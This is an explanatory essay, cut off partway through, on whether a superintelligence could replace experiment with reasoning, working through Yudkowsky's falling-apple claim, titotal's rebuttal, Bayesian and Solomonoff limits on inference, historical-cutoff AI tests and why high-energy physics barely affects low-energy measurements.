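# Can superintelligent reasoning replace experiment where nothing has been tested?

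## What would it mean for reasoning to replace experiment?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Writers on artificial intelligence disagree about how much such a system could find out just by thinking. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, is near the high end of the range. His story *That Alien Message* (2008) claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would have general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame of a falling apple. The technology writer Kevin Kelly is near the low end, and objects that experiments take time however fast anyone thinks. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, leans towards Kelly's view on biology. "At some level, you just have to try things," he told an interviewer. Commenters discussed the remark under *Dario probably doesn't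 believe in superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

New medicines, materials and weapons might follow quickly after a superintelligence arrives if reasoning can replace most experiments. Otherwise, they will come at the pace of laboratory work, and other people will have time to notice what is happening. The research institute Epoch AI complains in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* that almost nobody estimates how long AI systems of a stated ability would take to develop a given technology.

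### The vocabulary

The standard definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who described a superintelligence in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", whatever its physical make-up. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), Heninger and Johnson grant the system as much thinking power and memory as one likes, so long as it obeys the laws of physics. This version is convenient for studying limits because whatever stops that system also stops every weaker one.

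Neither definition mentions what the system would achieve. That is an advantage, because a definition that included such a forecast would settle the question in advance. The LessWrong post about Amodei, by its own account, uses the word "sloppily" to cover several beliefs, including that vast differences in intelligence would get round the bottlenecks that slow human progress. Several commenters reasonably objected that this is a forecast about superintelligence, not part of its meaning. A newer source of confusion is that President Trump ordered US federal agencies in September 2026 to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI*. The official term presumably covers even quite modest software.

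On the usual account, an experiment is a deliberate change to a system, made to learn from how it responds, and observation is watching without changing anything. Mikhalevich disputes this account in *Intervention and Experiment*. One of her cases is John Snow, the physician who traced cholera in nineteenth-century London to the water supply. Snow compared people who drank contaminated water with people who did not, without changing anyone's supply. He could do this because different companies and wells already served different households in a pattern close enough to random. Mikhalevich would count some studies of this sort as experiments, and Boyd and Matthiessen likewise deny that experiment is generally better evidence than observation.

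They may well be right, but their point gives little help to someone who hopes to rely on thought alone. Snow still had to collect facts that nobody had yet put together. Observation is also limited to what nature or society happens to supply. A machine with no forerunner can't be observed, so the choice is between building one and reasoning about it. Computer simulation counts as reasoning here because, as Mikhalevich notes, people who run simulations intervene only on a stand-in for the system they care about. Rerunning a simulation will not supply anything the stand-in leaves out.

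The last term is "regime", a range of conditions over which a system behaves in one characteristic way. The conditions may be temperature, pressure, energy, size, composition or complexity. Silicon, for example, is a semiconductor under everyday conditions and conducts electricity poorly, but it conducts like a metal when melted or squeezed to somewhat more than 100,000 atmospheres. A regime is untested if nobody has yet made a relevant measurement in it. A new object can still fall within a tested regime, as a new bridge of ordinary design in ordinary steel does. Heninger and Johnson advise trusting a theory only in the regimes where someone has tested it. This is a sensible rule of caution, but a large part of the dispute is whether a much better reasoner could safely break it.

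### None, fewer or sooner

People who say that reasoning can replace experiment may mean that a superintelligence would need no new experiments, that it would need far fewer than humans do, or only that it would finish the same experiments sooner. People can easily switch between these claims without noticing.

In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence would need fewer experiments, would finish them sooner, and would need no new experiments to answer some particular questions. They write that a good enough thinker can sometimes skip a test because earlier observations already contain the answer. Sometimes it can combine many tests into one complicated test and untangle the results afterwards, which makes sense when thinking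 is much easier than testing. And sometimes it can build equipment that runs the tests faster, or run many at once. They concede that even a civilization of very fast thinkers must occasionally wait for results, so refuting the claim that no experiment would ever be necessary does not refute their argument.

The claims imply very different timelines. Suppose a project needs a hundred week-long tests, one after another, which would take nearly two years. Cutting the number to ten would reduce that to ten weeks, while keeping all hundred but shortening each to a day would reduce it to a little over three months. The timeline would depend on the speed of thought alone only if no tests were needed. Evidence for one claim also doesn't necessarily support another. A fast robotic laboratory is evidence that testing can finish "sooner", but not that "none" is needed. A single problem that existing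 data cannot settle refutes "none" for that problem, but reasoning might still mean "fewer" tests.

Even a system that runs no new experiments reasons from past ones if it reads the scientific literature, which records a few centuries of them. First-principles calculations also depend on past experiments. They predict a system's behavior from basic physical laws without fitting the prediction to measurements of that system, but the laws came from experiments on other systems, as did inputs such as the charge of the electron. The question is therefore how far existing results can be extended. By definition, they include no relevant measurements from an untested regime, but they may still bear on it indirectly if the same laws hold there.

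### What a reasoner can fail to know

In *Essay on probabilities*, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces of nature and the situation of everything in it at one instant, and that was vast enough to work through all this. Such an intelligence would never need to experiment, because nothing in the past or future would be uncertain to it.

Laplace's intelligence knows the forces of nature, can calculate what follows from them, and knows the situation of every thing. A real reasoner may lack any of these. It faces unknown laws when it does not know the rules that govern the regime. It faces uncomputed consequences when it knows the rules but has not calculated what follows from them, or cannot. It faces unknown particulars when it knows the rules but lacks facts about the specific system.

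Occasionally people have had enough theory, data and calculation to predict an event by reasoning. Laplace describes how Alexis Clairaut predicted the return of Halley's comet. Newton had supplied the law of gravity, earlier astronomers had recorded the comet's visits of 1531, 1607 and 1682, and Clairaut did what Laplace calls "immense calculations" of the pull of Jupiter and Saturn. He predicted that the comet would come closest to the sun in April 1759, and he was right to within about a month. Nobody had experimented on a comet, but astronomers had watched this one several times, and observations of the planets had already shown that Newton's law held in those conditions.

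Most questions, even very simple ones, leave out information needed to answer them. Suppose someone hands over a lump of silicon and asks how well it conducts electricity, without mentioning its impurities, its temperature or the pressure on it.

A physicist in 1900 could not have explained why silicon conducts as it does, because the laws of quantum mechanics were still unknown. Today the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, describes the electrons in a piece of silicon well enough for any ordinary purpose.

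The equation is hard to solve because every electron interacts with every other, so nobody can treat them one at a time. If a physicist divides space into K points along each direction, describing the joint state of N electrons takes roughly K³ᴺ numbers. Two silicon atoms have 28 electrons between them. Even with a coarse grid of ten points in each direction, just storing their state would take 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The exact answer follows from a law that fits on one line, but nobody has computed it, so physicists use approximations, some of them very good.

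Even a perfect calculation would describe only pure, perfectly crystalline silicon at a stated temperature and pressure. The lump on the table may be impure, hot, or amorphous, with its atoms in disorder. Adding just one phosphorus atom for every fifty million silicon atoms makes the material conduct tens of thousands of times better than pure silicon at room temperature. So the most the reasoner can give is a conditional answer, a table listing the conductivity for every combination of phosphorus content, temperature and other conditions. The possible values run from a rather poor conductor to something close to a metal. Further reasoning about quantum mechanics can't identify the right entry, because quantum mechanics doesn't determine what was in the furnace. A cheap meter can measure the conductivity in seconds, but it does so by passing a small current through the lump, which is already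 a tiny experiment.

In the comments on *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, one commenter asks what it could mean, in principle, to need an experiment once the laws of physics fit on a postcard. This commenter argues that experiments establish the laws and after that only save computation. Another replies that experiments also teach contingent facts, such as how biology works. A third adds that even someone who could deduce biology from physics would need to know what a dog is before saying anything useful about it. The first commenter largely accepts this, but doubts that a superintelligence would need anywhere near as many experiments as humans do. The remaining disagreement is about how many experiments it would need, which seems the right question.

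Different kinds of ignorance need different remedies. More computing power can reduce the number of uncomputed consequences, though not always by enough. It helps much less with unknown particulars. A clever reasoner can guess at them from circumstances (a lump from a chip factory is probably very pure) and can work out which measurement would help most, but someone still has to take it. No one can measure everything perfectly, and Heninger and Johnson point out that in chaotic systems, such as the weather, small errors in the starting facts grow exponentially, so a forecast eventually fails even if the forecaster has the right laws.

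### How data change a belief

Claims about what a superintelligence could infer usually rest on Bayesian updating, the standard arithmetic for revising a belief in the light of data. The reasoner begins with a prior, the probability it gives to a hypothesis before seeing the data in question. It then asks how probable the data would be if that hypothesis were true, which is the likelihood. For two rival hypotheses A and B, the rule is

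new odds of A against B = prior odds × (likelihood under A ÷ likelihood under B).

If the lump came from a drawer in which one piece in five is pure and the rest contain phosphorus, the prior odds that it is pure are 1 to 4. A rough meter shows high resistance for 90% of pure pieces and 10% of the others. If it shows high resistance for this lump, the likelihood ratio is 9 to 1, so the odds become 9 to 4 and the probability that the lump is pure rises from 20% to about 69%.

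Suppose we have a photograph of a shiny grey lump instead of a meter reading. Pure pieces and pieces with phosphorus both look like that 95% of the time. Dividing 95% by 95% gives one, so the odds stay at 1 to 4, even after a thousand such photographs.

A more intelligent reasoner may think of hypotheses that others missed. It may also work out likelihoods more exactly, perhaps finding a faint difference in sheen that makes the photographs slightly informative after all. But it cannot use data to distinguish between hypotheses that predict those data equally well. Yudkowsky accepts this in *That Alien Message*, where he writes that data with exactly zero correlation to a quantity carry no information about it, and that one additional bit, a single yes or no, cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. Singling out one of a thousand equally likely hypotheses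 therefore takes at least about ten bits. This limit is not in dispute, and Yudkowsky argues that humans come nowhere near it.

The point of an experiment is to obtain data that the hypotheses predict differently. An untested regime can be awkward because two candidate laws may agree on every measurement ever made and differ only in conditions that nobody has tried. All the existing data would then leave the odds between the two laws unchanged from the prior.

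### When nobody can foresee the result

Whether reasoning can replace experiment matters for accidents because an agent that can work out what its actions will do can avoid the disastrous ones. If it can't work out what an action will do, it has to test the action, refrain from it, or take it without knowing the result.

Testing is the obvious choice when a test can be small, as with the lump and the meter. It is much less appealing when the only informative test is the dangerous act itself, or something close to it, because trying out an untested regime means entering it. In *That Alien Message*, the humans conclude that their universe is probably a simulation on someone else's computer. They decide not to probe it for bugs, in case they shut themselves down. Despite their great intelligence, they can't work out what would happen, so they give up whatever the probe might have taught them.

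A designer who doesn't know how things are can also hedge. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, in the If Anyone Builds It supplement, that a designer can take the ten best guesses and build a device that works under all of them. They cite the GPS satellites, which by their account carried two clock settings, one that used Einstein's theory and one that did not. A hedge can spare a designer the test, but it protects only against the possibilities on the list. For the satellites these were few and already known, whereas in an untested regime the true answer may be one that nobody has thought of.

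## How much physics could be inferred from very little data?

Physics should be the most favorable case for replacing experiment with thought. Its basic laws are short, they hold everywhere anyone has looked, and physicists have occasionally guessed them before the decisive measurements were made. The boldest well-known claim about how far such guessing could go is Yudkowsky's, about the falling apple and general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. He reaches it in *That Alien Message* through a story about people who must work out an alien physics from half a megabyte of data.

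### A message in the stars

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand has the potential of an Einstein. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one per second, each by a factor of exactly 256. Astronomers write down whether each star brightened or dimmed, which gives them one bit per second. The changes stop after about a month and a half, leaving them with 4,194,304 bits.

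People soon find structure in the stream. The bits fall into groups of 32, and the pattern roughly repeats every 512 groups, so the message seems to be a grid of 512 columns and 256 rows with 32 bits in each cell. It looks like a picture, but neighboring cells are more alike within a row than within a column, which would not be true of an ordinary picture on a symmetrical grid.

After years of analysis, two theories remain. In one, the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, with three dimensions of one type and two of another. In the other, the grid encodes a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that changes step by step under a fixed rule. To avoid fooling themselves, the scientists show bright students only the first 32 rows and check how well the students' models predict the other 224. The students reinvent both theories and find nothing better. There are also complicated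 models that fit the whole grid closely, but everybody assumes they are worthless.

Ten years later the stars flicker again. The first 128 bits of this Second Grid fit small movements of objects in the five-dimensional space and look nothing like the next step of any leading cellular automaton. About two minutes of new data decide between theories that a planet of geniuses had not settled in a decade of thought. The physicists then write equations for the moving objects. After another ten years, the Third Grid shows how the movements themselves change, and the physicists have to make major revisions to the equations. The grids start to look roughly as people expect only after that.

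The physicists can only observe the five-dimensional world, since nobody on Earth can touch it. But new observations keep arriving, and the physicists need them to correct their mistakes. Even millennia later, they do not fully know the alien physics. They make faster progress once they have persuaded the aliens to give them Internet access and can read a handful of alien physics papers. They learn far more from these papers than the aliens had, and go on to build molecular machines. So even Yudkowsky's ideal reasoners end up relying on the aliens' experiments. Because they get more out of each one, the story supports the claim that a superintelligence would need fewer experiments much better than it supports the claim that it would need none.

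Yudkowsky concludes that Einstein came nowhere near making efficient use of the data his senses gave him. He argues that mathematicians invented curved geometry before physics had any use for it, and that the laws of physics are not very complicated in absolute terms, so a good enough mind would consider the right theory very early. He says a superintelligence with a webcam would have general relativity as "a hypothesis under direct consideration" by the third frame of a falling apple, though "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics".

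### The ideal reasoner

The standard of efficiency in the story is Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of learning that the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff worked out in the 1960s. It is Bayesian updating with a particular prior. The prior covers every computer program that could print a stream of data and gives a program of L bits the weight 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight. As data arrive, the method discards every program whose output disagrees with them and uses the rest to predict the next bit, each in proportion to its weight. A program must also print the noise in the measurements, so a theory that fits the data badly needs a longer program to encode its errors.

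Suppose only two programs still fit the data, one 100 bits long and the other 103. The odds are 8 to 1 in favor of the shorter one. If they predict different values for the next bit, observing it will rule one of them out, but if they agree on every future bit, the odds will never change.

Yudkowsky's bound of one halving per bit holds here too. A reasoner that considers both values of a bit equally likely will eliminate half of its hypotheses, weighted by probability, either way. A reasoner that can already guess the bit will learn less on average. The bound is very generous. In principle, 4,194,304 bits could single out one of 2⁴¹⁹⁴³⁰⁴ equally likely hypotheses, and that number has more than a million digits. The equations of known fundamental physics would probably fit into a few kilobytes. Yudkowsky complains, with some justification, that people hear that a limit exists and assume it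 is low.

However, the bound applies to everything a stream of data could reveal, and little of that may be about gravity. Most of the bits in a video of an apple, for example, may describe the apple's skin.

Nobody can run Solomonoff induction. There are about 10³⁰¹ programs of 1,000 bits, and no general procedure can determine which of them will ever print anything. Yudkowsky calls it only a formalism, and he would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence will never come remotely close to using its data efficiently. A Solomonoff reasoner also skips the part of science that people find hardest, thinking of hypotheses, because it starts with all the computable ones. In that sense it has general relativity "under consideration" before anyone switches on the camera. Yudkowsky's claim is only interesting if three frames would raise the probability of relativity enough for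 a finite reasoner to notice it.

The ranking also depends on the choice of programming language. Relativity, for example, takes fewer bits in a language with curved geometry built in. Translating between languages adds at most a fixed number of bits to any program, which hardly matters if data keep coming in forever but could easily decide the ranking when there are only three frames.

### What three frames contain

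The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, replied to the apple passage in 2023. He takes it to mean that a superintelligence with no other information would rank Newton's law of gravity near the top of its hypotheses after three frames, and would find general relativity fairly likely after one frame of an apple and one of some grass. This reading is stronger than what Yudkowsky wrote, and titotal admits that others are possible. But he argues that merely writing down a theory is no achievement, since a monkey with a typewriter could do it.

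He grants that the superintelligence could infer from two frames in which the apple has turned slightly that there are objects and that they exist in three dimensions. With a third frame, it could also infer acceleration.

Suppose the webcam takes 30 frames a second and each pixel covers two millimeters of the scene. The distance the apple falls between frames then grows by about 11 millimeters, or five and a half pixels, each time. If the reasoner can locate the apple to a tenth of a pixel, three frames give the acceleration to within about 5%. Checking whether the acceleration is constant takes at least a fourth frame. The estimate is in pixels per frame per frame, because the reasoner can't tell from the images how much time passes between frames or how big the apple is.

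titotal's main complaint is about missing variables of this sort. To learn anything from a bent blade of grass, the reasoner would have to know the density of the grass and what keeps it upright, and a webcam records neither. More footage would not help much either. Once the reasoner is confident of the acceleration, he asks, what does frame 21 add to the first 20? A 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on produces an enormous amount of data about nothing.

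The apple may also fall for other reasons. The ground may exert a constant force on everything, objects may have some hidden property like electric charge, or the camera may be in an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires a body outside the frame about 10²⁵ times heavier than the apple, which titotal thinks makes it a poor candidate. He probably overstates the problem, since anyone who has thought of attraction between masses would naturally wonder about large masses outside the frame.

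He is right that the apples themselves give no sign of attracting each other. Two apples that fall side by side keep their distance, as far as any webcam can tell. For two apples of 0.1 kilograms half a meter apart, Newton's law gives each an acceleration of

a = Gm/r² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1) / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s².

This is more than ten times titotal's figure. He has roughly the right force but forgets to divide it by the mass of the apple. Alone in empty space, the apples would therefore meet after about thirty hours, not the five days he gives. In ten seconds each would move a little over a nanometer, which is still far too little for a webcam to detect. By his estimate, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, several billion times the pull of the other apple. The attraction between two bodies can be measured in a laboratory, but as titotal says, nobody does this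 by accident. To measure it in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish needed a delicate torsion balance, lead balls of about 160 kilograms and an enclosure to keep out drafts.

### Relativity against Newton

All this concerns Newton's law. The harder question is whether a video of an apple could favor Einstein's theory over Newton's.

Near the surface of the Earth, general relativity changes the pull of gravity by a fraction of about GM/rc², where M and r are the Earth's mass and radius and c is the speed of light. This is 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, a little less than one part in a billion. Over a fall of one meter, the predictions of Newtonian gravity and general relativity differ by less than a nanometer, and each pixel covers two million nanometers. Even if the difference were a full nanometer in every frame, a reasoner that located the apple to a tenth of a pixel would need more than fifty billion frames, or over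 fifty years of continuous video, to expect one bit of evidence for general relativity.

It would not gain even that, because almost all of the correction amounts to a slightly stronger pull, which Newton's theory also predicts if the Earth is about a billionth heavier. The reasoner has no independent way to weigh the Earth, so it could not tell whether the extra pull came from the correction or from a heavier Earth.

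Now suppose that the shortest program for relativity is k bits longer than the shortest program for Newton's theory. Solomonoff's prior puts the odds of relativity against Newton at 2⁻ᵏ. The likelihoods are practically equal, so

new odds ≈ 2⁻ᵏ × 1 = 2⁻ᵏ.

If k is 10, the odds are about 1 to 1,000 both before and after the apple falls. If k is 50, they are about one in a million billion. The video favors relativity over theories in which apples hover or fly sideways, but it favors Newton's law just as much. The same problem arises when Newton's law is compared with a still simpler rule, that everything accelerates downwards at a constant rate. Under Newton's law, gravity gets slightly stronger as the apple approaches the center of the Earth, but over one meter this shifts the apple by only about 50 nanometers.

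So Yudkowsky's sentence can be literally true if k is small or the superintelligence keeps a very long list of hypotheses, but that doesn't mean the superintelligence could rely on relativity for anything. It could instead work out where the theories disagree and ask for the relevant data, which might save a great deal of time.

Historically, those data came from astronomy. Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory allows. The usual figure for the discrepancy, given in Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), is about 43 arcseconds a century, or about a hundredth of a degree, though titotal gives 38. Relativity also implies that starlight passing close to the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, twice the Newtonian estimate, and astronomers checked this during the eclipse of 1919. Both were observations, so general relativity passed its famous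 early tests without any experiment in the strict sense. But the apple video contains no such data, which took telescopes and, for Mercury, generations of careful records to collect.

### Light, and what counts as simple

Readers of titotal's post objected that the light on the apple carries much more information than its fall. It produces shadows, reflections and colors, and perhaps passes through drops of water that bend it. A superintelligence might use these clues to work out Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity, magnetism and light, and then relativity. Einstein did roughly the second part, going from Maxwell's equations to relativity. *Nature*'s comment *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics* says that he developed special relativity, his earlier theory of space and time without gravity, after noticing that classical mechanics and Maxwell's equations treated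 light in contradictory ways.

This is a better idea than studying the fall, but an ordinary camera discards most of the information the reasoner would need. It stores three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, and each is a sum of the light over a wide band of wavelengths. Summing the light erases the fine dark lines that physicists use to identify hydrogen in sunlight. A spectrograph would preserve those lines and considerably improve the reasoner's prospects, but using one means giving the reasoner a better instrument, which is roughly what titotal was asking for.

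A related reply is that apples are themselves evidence about physical laws. In purely classical physics, an electron circling a nucleus would radiate away its energy almost at once, so there would be no stable atoms and no apples. A reasoner with enough computing power could look for simple laws that give rise to worlds with apples. This may well work as an argument for quantum mechanics, but the argument is much weaker for general relativity, because gravity contributes almost nothing to the structure of an apple. titotal also objects that the two pictures in his post were computer graphics, and the code that produced them included neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. His readers could answer that the artists had copied real apples and grass, but some traces of the laws were surely lost in the copying.

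The most serious reply questions whether k is positive at all. In the right notation, the central equation of general relativity fits on one line:

Rᵢₖ − ½gᵢₖR = −κTᵢₖ.

The left side describes the curvature of space and time, and the right side describes the matter and energy in it. Newton's law seems shorter partly because we learn about flat space and universal time at school and forget to count them as assumptions. A mind that had studied curved geometry for the equivalent of many lifetimes might find Einstein's theory more natural. Physicists who are certain of relativity still use Newton's theory for problems like a falling apple because it is much easier to compute with, so its convenience isn't evidence that it is true.

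titotal granted part of this. For someone who knew everything Einstein knew, including Maxwell's equations and the evidence that the speed of light is constant, general relativity may well have been the simplest theory that covered the facts. His superintelligence has three pictures and knows none of this. That seems right. It also means that the disagreement is almost entirely about the prior, because the apple leaves the odds between the two theories where they were.

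Physicists have had to choose between theories on such grounds before. After Michelson and Morley failed in 1887 to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium thought to carry light, Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects shrink in the direction of travel and so hide the effect. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that Einstein later explained the same result differently. His explanation required fewer special assumptions and led to general relativity, but no one could have chosen it over Lorentz's from Michelson and Morley's measurements alone.

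### Models from before Einstein

As titotal himself says, no real superintelligence would be limited to three frames. It would have read the physics literature. A more realistic test is to give an AI system the literature from before a discovery and see whether it makes the discovery by itself.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed such a test at an AI summit in New Delhi in 2026. According to The News International's *New AGI benchmark* (2026), he would train a system on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He would count success as proof of artificial general intelligence, a system with all the cognitive abilities of humans. He did not expect current systems to pass. According to HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea* (2026), he thinks they solve existing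 problems but don't generate new hypotheses of this caliber.

The choice of 1911 makes the test easier than it sounds. By then Einstein had already published special relativity, the idea that acceleration mimics gravity, and a first prediction that the Sun bends starlight. The mathematics of curved spaces was also in print. A system that passed would have finished work Einstein had begun, which would still be extraordinary but would be little evidence of what a system could infer from an apple.

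Michael Hla used a stricter cutoff for a project called Machina Mirabilis. He trained a language model with 3.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on 22 billion tokens (word fragments) of text from before 1900, then trained it further on physics texts. He also used reinforcement learning, which rewards better answers, to train it to work out why nineteenth-century physics could not explain certain observations. The model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* lists the photoelectric effect, the radiation of hot bodies and radioactive decay. This version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation, and a later one did better.

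The score is weak evidence. The anomalies led to quantum theory, not general relativity. More importantly, someone who knew the later history of physics picked them out and told the model they were a problem. A physicist in 1899 had to work out for himself which of many strange results would overturn the theory and which came from faulty instruments.

Failure would also be hard to interpret, because the models are so small. Meta trained its Llama 3 models in 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 700 times as many as Hla had. *Introducing talkie* describes a larger historical model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The programmer Simon Willison notes that the report takes up Hassabis's question as a research aim. But talkie itself can't be used for the test, since newspapers had covered relativity by 1930. Researchers can't enlarge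 the earlier collections at will either, because people printed only so much before 1911.

*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version for several breakthroughs, including evolution and quantum mechanics. The system may ask for experiments that were possible at the time. This seems a fairer imitation of science. It also changes the question, because a system that passed would have shown that it could choose experiments well, not that it could do without them. The same is true of tests by ARIA (2026), a British research agency, in which models are free to intervene in virtual worlds with hidden rules.

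### Good predictions without the law

A system can fail to find a law for reasons other than a shortage of data. In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues at Harvard and MIT trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, to predict the orbits of planets. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study*, its predictions were good, but the team's tests showed that it hadn't learned Newton's law of gravitation, from which the orbits follow.

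Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and his rules predict a planet's next position nearly as well as Newton's law, though only Newton's law also covers a falling apple. Training a network only to predict the next position therefore doesn't particularly favor learning about forces. Lack of data can't explain the network's failure to learn about them, because researchers can simulate as many orbits as they like.

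The result from Vafa and colleagues is a fair warning against taking accurate predictions as proof that a system has understood the physics. It is weak evidence about superintelligence, because they studied a specialized network with one narrow training goal. An ideal Solomonoff reasoner would behave differently, since it favors short programs, and one law of gravity is shorter than a long list of rules for particular orbits. It is still an open question whether anyone can build a system that searches effectively for short laws without trying every program.

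### Who thinks of the hypothesis?

Zahavy (2026), of Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* that language models lack this ability. He distinguishes between induction (finding patterns in data), deduction (deriving consequences from premises) and abduction (inventing an explanation for something surprising). He thinks language models are good at induction and increasingly good at deduction. He finds it plausible that a modern model could derive general relativity if given Einstein's physical assumptions of 1915, but thinks it could not come up with those assumptions itself.

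He argues that learning systems usually improve by reducing the error between their predictions and the data, and that around 1907 Newton's theory left almost no error to reduce. The only known anomaly was Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had explained by an undiscovered planet they named Vulcan. A system compressing the data would probably have added the planet too, because one more planet takes far fewer bits to describe than a new theory of space and time.

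Zahavy then follows Einstein's path. In 1907 Einstein had what he later called his happiest thought, that acceleration mimics gravity. titotal lists the accelerating spaceship as a rival to gravity, whereas Einstein concluded that no observer inside it could tell the two apart and built a theory on that idea. By 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had come very close to the right equations, but they gave them up because they wrongly concluded that the equations did not reduce to Newton's law for weak gravity, which delayed the theory by two years.

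If Zahavy has the history right, it supports Yudkowsky more than Zahavy intends. Einstein found general relativity with hardly any new data. Mistakes in his reasoning held him up, and a reasoner that didn't make them could presumably have had the theory by 1913. But Einstein also drew on many old experiments. Loránd Eötvös had shown to about one part in a billion that an object's weight is proportional to its resistance to acceleration, which is why all bodies fall alike. By comparison, three webcam frames give the acceleration of one apple to within 5%. Einstein also used observations of Mercury. He abandoned the earlier theory he had proposed in 1913 partly because it failed to account for the planet's orbit.

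The claim that language models are "structurally incapable" of such a leap is harder to accept. Zahavy argues for it but offers no experiment. He also concedes that a model could spot the contradiction between Maxwell's equations and Newton's absolute time, much as it spots a bug in a program. That contradiction is a sort of error signal, though it comes from comparing theories rather than from data. He proposes a system that can simulate physical situations, because Einstein, according to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, mentally played through the sensation of falling. This might help, but it isn't obvious that one needs anything like a body to consider what a falling man would feel, given that Einstein could explain the idea in a sentence.

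Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, reach a milder conclusion from a review of what AI has contributed to physics. They sort discoveries into new solutions and predictions, new equations, and new principles or mathematical frameworks. By July 2026, AI systems had produced plenty of predictions and several equations, including a formula for the concentration of dark matter, but no new framework. They attribute this to the difficulty of judging which ideas are worth years of work. Physicists rarely write down how they make that judgment, so models have little to learn it from. Shalyt and colleagues do not think the problem is a lack of creativity, because novel ideas are easy to produce, and they point to an OpenAI model that disproved a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős.

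Other physicists describe the gap in similar terms. Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟* reports that an OpenAI model solved 49 of 50 unpublished physics problems, and that in some cases where it disagreed with the experts, the experts were wrong. The physicist Suvrat Raju nevertheless says that current models lack the taste to choose a question worth asking. At Yale, John Sous and colleagues reviewed 250 model answers that physics benchmarks had marked wrong and found only 12 real physics errors. According to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*, Sous expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, but says it is "not clear yet" whether it can carry out research from beginning to end.

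A lack of taste may not be a permanent limit, and Shalyt and colleagues suggest a sensible way to find out. Researchers could put AI systems in artificial worlds with hidden laws, or give them only the physics of an earlier period. If the systems found simple theories there but nothing comparable about the real world, the obstacle might lie in the physics, because the remaining laws may be too complicated or impossible to test.

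Quantum gravity, the unfinished attempt to combine general relativity with quantum mechanics, may already be such a case. In November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page proposal for a theory of gravity in empty space, developed with extensive help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports the claim that the theory gives finite answers where earlier calculations gave infinities, and recovers Einstein's equations at low energies. Reactions were mixed, and the mathematical physicist Peter Woit called it a "publicity stunt". Even if the mathematics is flawless, recovering Einstein's equations at low energies cannot distinguish the proposal from other theories that also recover them. As Science 2.0 points out, physicists already had string theory and loop quantum gravity but lacked experimental evidence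 to show which, if any, is right.

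## Can data from tested conditions reveal the laws of untested ones?

The rival theories of quantum gravity lack decisive data partly because physics at very high energies has almost no effect at low energies, for reasons physicists understand fairly well. This weak effect limits what anyone could infer about untested energies from existing measurements, but it is also why the laws of ordinary matter can be complete while much else in physics remains unknown.

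### Why high energies have so little effect

Particle physicists measure energy in electron volts (eV). Breaking a chemical bond takes a few eV. The Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful particle accelerator ever built, collides protons at a little over 10¹³ eV. Quantum effects of gravity should become strong only at around 10²⁸ eV, the Planck scale.

In quantum theory, an unknown particle too heavy for any accelerator to produce can still slightly affect how lighter particles behave. In 1975 Thomas Appelquist and James Carazzone showed, in what is called the decoupling theorem, that these effects normally either change the constants of the low-energy theory, such as the electron's charge, or get smaller as the unknown particle gets heavier. According to *Appearing Out of Nowhere* (2014), the theorem applies if the full theory is renormalizable (physicists can absorb its infinities into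 a few constants), the heavy masses are well above the light ones, and the energies in question are far below the heavy masses.

Physicists can't infer the heavy particle from the changed constants, because they find the electron's charge by measuring it, and the measured value already includes whatever the particle contributes. Nobody knows what the charge would be without that contribution, just as nobody watching the apple could tell Einstein's correction from a slightly heavier Earth.

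The other contributions are easiest to see in an effective field theory, which describes nature only below some energy Λ. The physicist Sean Carroll (2021), in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, gives the example of a single field φ with potential energy

V = ½m²φ² + c₃Λφ³ + c₄φ⁴ + (c₅/Λ)φ⁵ + (c₆/Λ²)φ⁶ + …

In the units physicists use here, φ has the dimension of energy and every term must have the dimension of energy to the fourth power, so φ⁶ must be divided by Λ². The c's have no units, and physicists expect them to be around one. At energy E, the φ⁶ term is therefore smaller than the φ⁴ term by a factor of about (E/Λ)². Other effects of high-energy physics are also suppressed by (E/Λ)ⁿ, where n is usually one or two.

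For collisions at 10 TeV, physics at the Planck scale and n = 2, this gives

(10¹³ / 10²⁸)² = 10⁻³⁰.

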